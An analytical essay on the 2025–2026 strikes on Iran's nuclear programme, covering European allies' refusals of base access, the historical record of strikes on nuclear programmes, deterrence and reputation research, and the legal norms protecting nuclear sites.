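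An embargo would have been hard to impose. The European Union negotiates trade as a single bloc, and the American emergency-powers law that Trump might have used requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, which Spain hardly seems to be. Eleven days after the second order, Spain won the football World Cup, and Trump said he had "no tension" with Sánchez or anyone else (Gungor 2026, *Trump says no tension with Spain's Sanchez following World Cup win*).

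By early August there was still no formal ban, and Spanish officials said that trade was unchanged. But El Español's *La discreta estrategia de Trump para aislar a la economía española* (2026) alleged that Washington was quietly encouraging American companies to limit their investments in Spain. If that is true, Spain may be suffering real economic harm, but the bases can be only part of the reason. The newspaper traces the campaign back many months and also blames Spain's low defence spending and its closeness to China. Trump's July order was also partly about Spain's refusal to spend 5% of its national income on defence.

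Germany suffered a more concrete penalty even though it had kept its bases open. In late April Merz said that Iran's leaders were humiliating the United States and that Washington had no strategy. Within days the Pentagon announced that about 5,000 of the 36,000 American troops in Germany would leave over six to twelve months. It said the decision followed a thorough review, but Trump had threatened the cut earlier that week while quarrelling with Merz, so it looked like a punishment. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said it suggested that American commitments depended "on the president's mood".

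If Reed was right, granting access is a poor way for an ally to guard against abandonment. Snyder's trade-off depends on support today bringing some protection later. An ally that can lose troops over a critical remark may decide that it gets too little in return for risking entrapment.

Trump has not always carried out such threats. In his first term he announced the withdrawal of about 9,500 troops from Germany, but it never started and President Biden cancelled it. In November 2026, European governments expected a cut of about 5,000 troops across the continent, most of them from Germany, after fearing a loss of as many as 25,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). This cut may be largely the one announced in May. A 2025 law also prevents the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe unless it first consults the allies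 and studies the risks.

The base refusals made Trump want to leave Europe. But people familiar with the discussions said the cut was smaller because Europe was spending more on defence and Pentagon leaders had realised how much they relied on European bases to fight Iran.

Diplomats said that the final decision on the US military presence in Europe would probably slip into 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US to delay review of military presence in Europe* (2026). The review also covers how American forces may use their bases. Washington has sent allies questionnaires about access to military facilities and airspace, according to Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026). It apparently wants to know before the next crisis which allies will grant access. Trump's impatience also has some support at home, where 53% of adults said in March that allies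 should help if the United States asks, according to YouGov's *Alliances Experiment* (2026).

### The countries within Iran's reach

European governments mostly risked a quarrel with Trump, while states nearer to Iran risked missile attacks. In June 2025, Iran responded to the American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. On the night of 7 July 2026, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, American forces struck air defences and launch sites in southern Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then targeted American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US attacks on Iran 'absolutely necessary,' says NATO chief*.

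A few days later Iran's foreign ministry turned this into a general warning that Iranian forces might treat any territory or facilities used to strike Iran as "a legitimate target", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Condemns US Strikes, Issues Warning to US Allies* (2026). The warning had some basis in law, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit it. A host government that thinks an attack is illegal therefore has a legal as well as a military reason to close its bases.

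Neighbouring governments publicly blamed Iran, which had presumably hoped to make them press Washington to stop. Kuwait condemned Iran's "heinous" aggression, and Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, said that the Gulf states could not remain a target while Tehran hesitated between escalation and peace. Iran had also hit Qatari and Saudi tankers, so it could not easily claim to be attacking only American forces.

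Public statements are limited evidence of what Gulf leaders thought. Gulf states depend on American air defences, and criticising the United States during a bombardment would have been unwise. But retaliation against a host state can clearly push it closer to the attacker, at least while the fighting lasts, because it gives the host a grievance of its own, whatever it thought of the original strike.

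Allies that refuse to join the attack still face danger. France criticised the war but had to send forces to protect its base in Abu Dhabi.

### Why were Europeans milder in June 2025?

European governments had reacted differently to the first attack on Iran. Four days after Israel began bombing in June 2025, Merz said Israel was doing "the dirty work" for everyone. When the United States joined in, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany repeated that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon and urged it to negotiate. Macron said the American strikes had no legal basis, though he shared their aim. Mark Rutte, the secretary general of NATO, denied that the strikes broke international law.

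That autumn Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement and used a clause in the agreement to bring back UN sanctions. Washington did not seriously threaten any European government over the June bombing.

Both attacks were preventive, and neither had the Security Council's approval. Those two features alone were therefore not enough to cause a crisis between the United States and its allies.

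The second attack differed from the first in so many ways that no one can say which difference mattered most. It lasted months and targeted Iran's government as well as its weapons. The bombers that struck Fordow in 2025 flew from Missouri and back, so European leaders did not have to decide publicly whether to let them use European runways. It is much harder for a government to host an attack it dislikes than to overlook one. The longer war also closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised European energy prices.

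Europe's relations with Trump had also deteriorated. In January 2026 he threatened Danish sovereignty over Greenland and threatened eight European members of NATO with tariffs, and the EU answered with countermeasures. Matthijs writes that Europe seemed ready to defend its interests more assertively for the first time since Trump's return. Some of the refusals in March may have reflected this new assertiveness as much as the war.

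Leaders' stated reasons offer some guidance. Starmer mentioned Iraq and regime change, Sánchez mentioned the law, and many others complained about a lack of consultation. But leaders choose reasons that sound good at home, and several of these objections would have applied in 2025, when the same governments said much less. The objection about regime change most clearly distinguishes the two attacks.

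When the United States bombed Iran in July 2026 after the attacks on shipping, Rutte called the strikes "absolutely necessary", and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said Iran had to see that others would not accept breaches of the ceasefire. Trump was still president and the war was the same, but this time Washington could point to something Iran had just done. This suggests that a recent provocation makes an attack much easier for allies to defend. But Europe also needed the shipping lane open, and Rutte spends much of his time trying to keep Trump in the alliance, so the provocation may not fully explain their support.

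### Has the alliance broken?

Defense One's *Why the Iran war is breaking the US‑European strategic alliance*, by a scholar of alliances, makes the longest argument that the war is doing so. It compares the war to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt together with Israel and hid the plan from Washington. It finds Iraq a poorer comparison because in 2003 George W. Bush wanted European governments in his coalition and asked the UN for authorisation, whereas Trump wanted access to their bases but not their advice. Europeans learned from Suez that they could not act without American consent, and the essay argues that they are now learning from the Iran war that the United States will act without theirs.

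| | Suez, 1956 | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or main aim | Regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised | Remove weapons of mass destruction and Saddam Hussein | Destroy Iran's missiles and nuclear programme; Trump also called for an uprising |
| Treatment of allies beforehand | Britain and France deceived the United States | Months of public argument at the UN and in NATO | Little or no consultation |
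| What objecting allies did | The United States threatened the pound until Britain withdrew | Turkey refused passage to US ground troops; Germany opposed the war but left US bases open | Spain closed its bases and airspace; Italy and France refused some requests; Britain set conditions |
| Later repair | A US–British nuclear agreement in 1958 | France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009 | Joint action at the IAEA in November 2026 |

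Suez is the better comparison for the insult of being left out, but a worse one for the power allies have to respond. The United States could force Britain to withdraw because Britain needed American help to protect its currency, which illustrates Pressman's point about using power as well as having it. No European government could put similar pressure on Washington in 2026.

Allies also partly reconciled after both earlier crises. Britain and the United States were sharing nuclear weapons secrets within two years of Suez. France drew a different lesson, built its own bomb and left NATO's military command in 1966. Damage to an alliance can take ten years to show, so it is too early, after nine months of quarrelling and partial reconciliation over Iran, to know whether this rift will last.

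Some of the evidence for a break is also older than the war. The Defense One essay cites the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine as a sign that Europe is acting independently, but European leaders agreed to the loan in December 2025. European defence spending was already rising too. The war may have strengthened an existing movement towards independence.

More recent events point towards cooperation. In a joint statement to the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors who wanted to return to the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the four governments were worried about the uranium the agency could no longer account for. By then, European diplomats were describing better relations between Washington and NATO.

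The November statement shows that allies can disapprove of an attacker without sympathising with its target. France had refused in March to let weapons for the war cross its territory, yet in November it joined Washington in pressing Iran to let the inspectors back in. This does not mean that the Europeans had come to support the February attack. They had wanted inspectors in Iran for more than twenty years, and could still want them while thinking the war illegal.

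### Do allied publics mind?

American leaders have long feared that foreign publics would turn against them if they used extreme force. General Matthew Ridgway warned that using nuclear weapons might leave the United States "friendless and isolated in a hostile world". Joshua Schwartz tested this idea in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), with three survey experiments in the United States and one in India. In each, respondents judged a nuclear attack, and Schwartz varied which country carried it out.

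Respondents were about as willing to approve of a nuclear attack by an ally or close partner as of one by their own government, and no more likely to call it immoral. They approved less of attacks by other countries, and the same gap appeared when the weapons were conventional. Schwartz attributes this to group loyalty, with people seeing violence by a friendly country as protecting a group they belong to. He had formally recorded the opposite prediction before running the experiments.

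If this holds for European views of preventive strikes, Europeans should judge an American strike roughly as they would judge one by their own government. They may still judge it harshly. In Tomz and Weeks's experiment, Britons were less willing than Americans to support a preventive strike by their own government. British opposition to an American strike could therefore come from a dislike of preventive strikes and involve little hostility to the United States.

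Schwartz's theory also implies that a friendly country can lose the leniency it usually receives. A government that threatens to annex a neighbour's territory and calls its allies cowards may stop seeming like part of the group. His experiments don't test this, and they cover how Americans and Indians judge other countries, whereas the question in 2026 was how Europeans would judge the United States. His findings about the use of nuclear weapons also may not apply to an air raid on enrichment plants, though people who forgive an ally for using nuclear weapons should probably forgive it for an air raid.

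Other research suggests that an attacker's behaviour matters as well as its identity. In survey experiments in France, Britain and the United States, people read about a foreign civil war in which the government's or the rebels' forces either obeyed the laws of war or broke them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.55 to 0.60 for forces that obeyed the laws and 0.35 to 0.40 for forces that broke them. Respondents were also more willing to send economic aid to law-abiding forces, although support for intervening militarily for them stayed fairly low.

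Those rules govern how combatants fight, but most objections to the Iran war concerned the decision to start it. The experiments also described unnamed foreign forces, with which respondents had no history. An attacker could reasonably expect to lose less allied support by sparing civilians. It is less certain that waiting for a Security Council vote would also help, because respondents never had to judge an attack that began without one.

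## Do strikes stop the programme and deter other rivals?

A government willing to fall out with its allies over a strike hopes to delay its rival's programme and discourage other states from starting one. But a strike that destroys a reactor may also persuade those states that only a finished bomb would keep them safe.

### The record since 1942

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their study of attacks on nuclear programmes. They set out to collect every known attack since 1941, and judged 16 attacks up to 2007 by whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. By that standard, a raid can succeed even if the target eventually gets a bomb or becomes more determined to build one.

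Attacks during wars were the least effective. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, but set back production by only a few months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In the 1991 Gulf War many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear plants, and some plants were not hit because the United States did not know about them. Peacetime raids did cause delays, but modest ones.

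There is very little evidence on peacetime raids. Fuhrmann and Kreps knew of only two by 2012, Osirak and al-Kibar, and historians still argue about whether the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's programme or spurred it on. They also say that some attacks scared off foreign suppliers, and that France refused to help Iraq's programme after 1981. That overstates France's refusal, since talks on rebuilding the reactor lasted until 1984.

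They found that the strikes that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. Strikes that early are also the hardest to justify legally and the most likely to be condemned. Amos Yadlin drew much the same conclusion from taking part in both Israeli raids.

### Attackers choose easy targets

Governments have planned many more of these attacks than they have carried out. Fuhrmann describes several that came close.

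| Who considered attacking | Target | Why the attack did not happen | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Officials thought the military costs too high | First test in 1964 |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| India, 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Called off, partly for fear of international condemnation | Tests in 1998 |
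| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Military costs; a diplomatic deal ended the crisis | First test in 2006 |

All four of these programmes produced a bomb, while neither of the two that Israel bombed in peacetime did. We can't tell how much of that difference was due to the bombing, because attackers struck where the job was easy. In Iraq and Syria, Israel had to destroy only one main facility, and neither country was on the verge of a weapon. By contrast, North Korea could have retaliated against Seoul, and a raid on Kahuta might have started a war between India and Pakistan.

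*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, found that three things made a government more likely to attack a nuclear programme or seriously consider it: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and opposed foreign policies. Another team later reran the study's code on the original data and got the same figure for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case.

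The same study found no sign that fear of condemnation affects a government's willingness to strike. Yet Fuhrmann's own cases include India, whose officials said they feared it, and George W. Bush, who turned down the Syrian raid partly because he expected "severe blowback". Both findings can be right, because Bush and Indira Gandhi had already seriously considered an attack by the time they worried about how it would look. Fear of condemnation may do little to stop governments from considering a strike but still change a close decision.

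In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the newspapers suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in April 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites fourteen months later. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory well, although it is only one case.

They also doubted that an attack would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, probably including some secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly. In her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer made a similar but more general argument. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide after a raid that starting again is not worth it. A state that can already produce its own fissile material has experts, officials and money committed to the programme, and can replace its losses faster. She put Iran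 in that group, and warned that an attack might speed up its path to a bomb unless somebody also gave it a reason not to build one.

### Iran since June 2025

The June 2025 bombing did more physical damage than sceptics had expected. Murphy reports that it destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* lays out that summer's dispute among analysts over whether the bombing had delayed the programme by months or ended it for years. The Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi telling the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites.

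The delay at those plants is at least sixteen months and still growing, so the forecast that Iran would rebuild quickly has been wrong so far. But Grossi was talking only about the damaged sites, and a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to rebuild elsewhere.

Iran's enriched uranium is a bigger problem. Before the war, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has not said what happened to it. It may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved it before the strikes.

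In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors cancelled a visit planned for the day Israel attacked. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Fuhrmann and Kreps had warned about this problem, since an air force can't target a site without knowing where it is.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. That autumn they visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency also said that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. This statement reflects the agency's lack of knowledge and is not evidence that Iran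 did so.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president keeps threatening its nuclear facilities. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

This worry is convenient for a government with something to hide. Iran removed the agency's cameras from one workshop in 2021, long before anyone openly bombed it, and the Western powers say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. But the worry isn't absurd, because whatever the inspectors intended, the United States would learn from their report which halls had survived and might bomb those next.

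#### Did the 2026 war hit nuclear sites again?

Published accounts differ on what the strikes on Iran have hit since 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune writes that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan have been hit again, and Hürriyet Daily News also mentions strikes on nuclear facilities. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026), written as the attack began, said the targets appeared to include what was left of the nuclear infrastructure. The Associated Press, describing the attacks of 28 February, lists command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields, but no nuclear sites.

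These accounts are compatible if the AP's list covers only the opening attacks and the others cover the whole war. Some nuclear sites were probably hit again, but none of the accounts describes how badly they were damaged. This uncertainty makes little difference to the question of delay, because the Bulletin notes that Iran was not enriching uranium when the second war began, so the 2026 attack cannot have stopped enrichment.

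The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that no air campaign can eliminate Iran's programme without ground troops. Events so far support the slightly narrower claim that bombing can wreck a plant, but finding out where 440 kg of uranium has gone requires on-site inspection. The bombing also gave Iran a reason to refuse access.

### Showing resolve, breaking a promise

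Even if Iran never rebuilds its nuclear programme, Israel and the United States would also want the strikes to deter other rivals. A strike strengthens the attacker's reputation for resolve by showing that it will carry out its threats, but it may also weaken assurance, the credible promise that a rival which complies will be left alone. A threat works only with both, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to stop.

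Suppose a government values its nuclear programme at 30 and would lose 100 in an attack. It thinks the chance of an attack is 50% if it continues the programme and 10% if it stops. Stopping would cut its expected loss by 40, which is more than the programme is worth, so it stops. Then it sees another country bombed while inspectors are still working there. It now thinks the chance of an attack is 90% if it continues and 70% if it stops. Stopping would cut its expected loss by only 20, so it continues, even though it is more convinced than before that its rival is willing to attack.

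Iran's experience gives other governments little evidence that cooperation brings safety. All three sites that the United States bombed in June 2025 were declared and under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Days before the American attack, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. When Israel attacked, American and Iranian officials were due to hold another round of talks that weekend. In February 2026, Iran was bombed two days after a round of talks.

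But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked, and no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60%. Another government could reasonably conclude that Iran was in danger because it was halfway to a bomb, and that a country with a plainly civilian programme has nothing to fear.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) supports that reading. It finds that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly failed to deter attack, and that Iran became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. Iran's leaders came to think that advertising the programme might invite an attack, so they moved closer to a weapon quietly while trying to calm relations abroad. Iran's security also declined because Israel crippled Hezbollah in 2024 and the Assad government fell that December.

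If it is dangerous to stop just short of a bomb, a government can either give up the option of building one or rush to build one in secret. MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* says the June war eclipsed the strategy Iran had followed since the 1980s, which was to acquire the technology for a bomb without building one. As the title suggests, North Korea is the obvious model for a government that chooses to rush.

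Libya and North Korea are the usual examples in this argument. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes in December 2003. In 2011 NATO bombed the country, and rebels killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the Americans had talked Libya into disarming and then attacked it. North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has attacked it since.

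The comparison between Libya and North Korea is imperfect. NATO intervened in Libya because of a civil war, with the Security Council's authorisation, and Libya had been far from a working weapon. North Korea had already avoided attack in 1994, before it had tested a bomb, because its artillery would have made a war so destructive. But whether assurances work depends on what other governments believe, and a leader deciding whether to disarm may give more weight to Gaddafi's death than to the legal background to it.

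### Do governments learn from past behaviour?

All this assumes that governments draw conclusions from each other's conduct, which some scholars doubt. Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that a state gains a reputation only when observers explain its actions by its character rather than its circumstances. Daryl Press found in 2005 that leaders judged an opponent by its power and its interests in the dispute, and ignored its past conduct.

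If Press is right, a Saudi or Turkish planner can learn very little from Israel's attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran about what Israel would do next time. The planner would ask what Israel has at stake and whether its aircraft can do the job. He would still learn something from a strike, because it demonstrates the attacker's power. Until June 2025, for example, nobody had seen the heaviest American conventional bomb used against a buried plant.

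Mercer's argument also only partly undercuts the case for deterrence. He thought people attribute behaviour they dislike to the character of whoever did it, and they dislike being attacked by an enemy. A state that bombs its rivals can therefore get a reputation for resolve among them, though Mercer thought enemies rarely get one for weakness.

Later research gives more support to the idea that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states which had backed down in earlier disputes faced more challenges afterwards. They also pointed out that leaders may infer a state's interests from its past behaviour. For example, an official who writes that Israel has a vital interest in stopping hostile states from getting the bomb might have learned that from the Osirak strike, but a historian would classify the remark as evidence of interests rather than reputation.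 In an experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, people judging a country's resolve relied on its past actions as well as its strength and its stakes.

The effect might also be hard to see in archives because a state known for backing down will avoid confrontations unless it cares about them unusually strongly. So in the crises that do happen, it may look about as firm as any other state.

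Israel's raids suggest that a reputation for bombing reactors can lead rivals to conceal their programmes instead of abandoning them. Israel had that reputation after 1981, yet Syria started building a reactor in secret, and Iran dispersed its plants and buried one inside a mountain. Both governments seem to have believed the threat. Other states may have been deterred altogether, but they would have had no reason to announce it.

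### Trump's reputation or America's?

The lesson of a strike might last only as long as the leader who ordered it. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested this with two survey experiments, one about countries called A and B and one about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. They measured reputation as

θ = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before)

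If people think a country has a 70% chance of standing firm when it stood firm last time, and a 40% chance when it backed down, then θ is 0.3. The experiment varied whether the earlier crisis had happened under the same leader or a previous one.

Respondents drew large conclusions even when the leader had changed, so most of the reputation belonged to the country. Their conclusions were about half as large again when the same leader was still in office. This suggests that about two thirds of what observers learn from one president's conduct would still apply to the next. The leader's share was larger when the leader had more influence over foreign policy. Trump ordered both attacks on Iran without asking Congress, so his share of this reputation may be larger.

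Trump's successor would inherit some of the fear, but presumably also some of the distrust. Renshon and colleagues measured reputations for resolve, so we can only guess whether a reputation for breaking promises also attaches partly to the leader and partly to the country.

Another experiment comes closer to the problem of assurance. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a hypothetical scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

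The reminder about China's broken commitment cut belief by 0.40 points, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the share of believers fell by 5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The build-up was the same in every version, so the difference came from the broken promise and from which country had broken it.

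For preventive strikes, this suggests that the governments an attacker most needs to reassure will hold a broken promise against it most, while its friends will be more forgiving, much as Schwartz found with nuclear attacks. However, respondents were no less willing to work with either country, and the results on other trust questions were inconsistent and not specific to China. A build-up is also much milder than an air raid, so the experiment may understate how much bombing a country during negotiations damages the credibility of later promises.

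### When force makes the target more determined

Threats are supposed to work by making it more damaging to resist. Yet victims are often more willing to fight after an attack, as the United States was after Pearl Harbor. It is hard to show from history that the attack is the cause, because the victim may already have been willing to fight. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) addresses this problem with survey experiments in which Americans read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. The accounts varied in whether an American died and how.

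An attack on the American forces raised the share willing to use military force from 40% to 64%. It also made people more ready to accept casualties, economic losses and a risk of war. But besides provoking people, an attack might also make them think China is more hostile than they had thought. In another version, the planes were flying dangerously close together and collided by accident, killing the American pilot. Respondents thought no worse of China's intentions than when the planes narrowly missed each other, but they still wanted a tougher response.

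The pilot's death made respondents want to press on if it happened in a confrontation, but not if it happened in a storm on a routine patrol. Respondents who read about the confrontation also gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Dafoe and colleagues think this reflects concern for honour and reputation, though they say more work is needed to separate the motives.

Iranian planners are in a different position from Americans reading about one dead pilot, who belonged to the stronger side and had lost very little capacity to fight. Iran lost its enrichment plants, many senior commanders and its supreme leader. It may well be angrier and more determined than before but unable to do much about it for years, so a lull in its nuclear programme is weak evidence of what its leaders want.

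Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (June 2025) predicted that many in Tehran would call for a redoubled nuclear effort, since the attack had exposed how weak Iran's conventional defences were. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (June 2025) predicted that a nuclear-armed Iran would become more likely in the long run. No public evidence shows that Iran has since decided to build a bomb, but that does not refute the forecasts, because Iraq hid its own work for a long time after the Osirak strike.

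### Telling deterrence from provocation

The missing uranium would be the most useful single piece of evidence. If inspectors eventually find all 440 kg where it was in June 2025, it will be hard to argue that the attack set off a race for the bomb. If some of it turns up in a plant Iran never declared, much will depend on when Iran built the plant and moved the material. Material moved before the attack would point to an older plan.

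A lasting ceasefire would test Iran's stated reason for keeping inspectors out. If the United States stopped threatening the sites and Iran then let inspectors in, the obstacle would have been a lack of assurance, as Iran claims. If Iran kept setting new conditions after a year or two of quiet, the threats would look much more like an excuse. To run this test, the United States would have to give up the threat before it knew the result.

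Deterrence of other states will be harder to observe. A deterred government should give up plans for enrichment or accept stricter inspections, especially if Israel or the United States regards it as an enemy. A government that has concluded from North Korea's example that nuclear weapons protect against attack would declare fewer sites, build deeper underground and let inspectors see less, and it might also seek a nuclear-armed protector. Some governments will do these things for other reasons, above all if they come to believe that Iran is getting a bomb. The best evidence would therefore come from states that have much to fear from the attackers but little from Iran.

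Many years must pass without signs of a secret programme before their absence is meaningful evidence that none exists. If outsiders had a one-in-five chance each year of uncovering such a programme, they would miss it about half the time over three years. With no inspectors at the main sites, the yearly chance of detection in Iran could be lower.

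## Have repeated attacks weakened the norm against them?

Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined it in Iran. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for the raid on Iraq. In March 2026, with the second war on Iran under way, the Council condemned only Iran, for firing on neighbouring states. This difference does not by itself show that the norm against such attacks has collapsed, because Iraq in 1981 had a better record with inspectors than Iran in 2026, and the United States, one of the attackers in 2026, had a veto.

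### A broken norm or a changed one?

A rule can survive frequent violations. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a government confirms a rule if it breaks it but defends itself by claiming one of the rule's own exceptions. The norm is at greater risk if governments stop offering excuses, if nobody objects, or if objections never have consequences for the violator.

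A state can also accept the rule but claim an excuse so broad that little of the rule remains. On 28 February 2026 the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, presented the Islamic Republic's 47 years of hostility and terrorism to the Council as a series of armed attacks, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). That argument could excuse the use of force against Iran at almost any time since 1979.

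The norm can change only if someone proposes a different rule that every state could use and other states accept it. A norm can also fade without being replaced, if governments keep repeating it but do nothing to those who break it.

### The special rules for nuclear sites

Besides the Charter's general ban on force, some rules protect nuclear sites in particular. They cover less than one might expect.

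Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, governs conduct during war. Its Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It also forbids attacks on nearby military targets that could have the same effects. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

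Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects nuclear power stations because its drafters were worried about fallout and these were the nuclear sites most likely to produce it. The article does not cover Osirak, which was a research reactor, or Natanz and Fordow, which are uranium enrichment sites. Attackers must still follow the ordinary rules on sparing civilians when they strike such sites. Israel, Iran and the United States have never ratified the protocol.

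Article 56 is more relevant to Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station. *Iran Demands Zero-Tolerance on Nuclear Strikes Attacks*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna counts 17 waves of attacks on the country's inspected nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. The mission says that one of them hit a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor and caused casualties. It also quotes the head of the IAEA as warning that a direct hit could cause a "very high release of radioactivity". The count and the casualties are Iran's own claims. If the distance is right, the attack created the kind of risk that Article 56 exists to prevent.

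The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states vote, has gone further than the protocol. Its resolutions 444 of 1985 and 533 of 1990 oppose armed attacks on any nuclear installation devoted to peaceful purposes. The second includes sites still under construction and states that an attack on an inspected site would require the Security Council to act immediately. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave room for an attacker to argue that the site was not peaceful. According to Al-Ahed News, Iran says that it proposed both and that the United States rejected both. Iran had itself bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, but it took up the issue because Iraqi aircraft were bombing its unfinished plant at Bushehr in the mid-1980s.

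India and Pakistan avoided the argument about peaceful purposes in an agreement signed in December 1988. Each promised not to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers enrichment plants as well as reactors, and its wording is broad enough to include sabotage. Every January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites it protects.

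The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites works between two states that each have such sites to lose. During their four-day conflict in May 2025, rumours spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear store at Kirana Hills, and the Indian air force denied it. One would expect that denial if the norm mattered, though India also had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Israel and Iran could hardly copy the arrangement, because Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal and Iran has not told inspectors where its enriched uranium is.

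### What governments said, from 1981 to 2026

Nobody seems to have counted reactions to all the main attacks by the same method. *Israel and US attacks against Iran (2025)* catalogues the legal positions that states and international organisations took on the June 2025 attacks. Comparing the share of governments that condemned each attack would require similar catalogues for the other attacks.

The table below covers only the Security Council's fifteen members. The 1981 figure counts votes. The June 2025 figure counts the members that *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) lists as sceptical about the legality of the American bombing when the Council met on 22 June: Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone. Iran and Iraq also objected but had no seat. The 2026 figure is a minimum and counts China, Colombia, France and Russia, whose criticism appears in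 Just Security's article and in *A World Divided* (India's World).

| Attack | What the Security Council did | Members that condemned it or doubted its legality | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Condemned Israel | 15 of 15 | "Clear violation" of the Charter (the Council) |
| Syria, 2007 | Passed nothing | No vote to count | Mostly silence |
| Iran, June 2025 | Met in emergency session, passed nothing | 5 of 15 | The United States acted "to alleviate that threat" (Britain) |
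| Iran, 2026 | Condemned Iran's retaliation | At least 4 of 15 | "We did not participate in these strikes" (Britain, France and Germany) |

The fall from fifteen exaggerates the change, because members have to take a side when they vote on a condemnation but can talk about something else in a speech. The United States voted to condemn Israel's raid in 1981, but it would certainly have vetoed a condemnation of its own bombing in 2025, so there was little point in drafting one.

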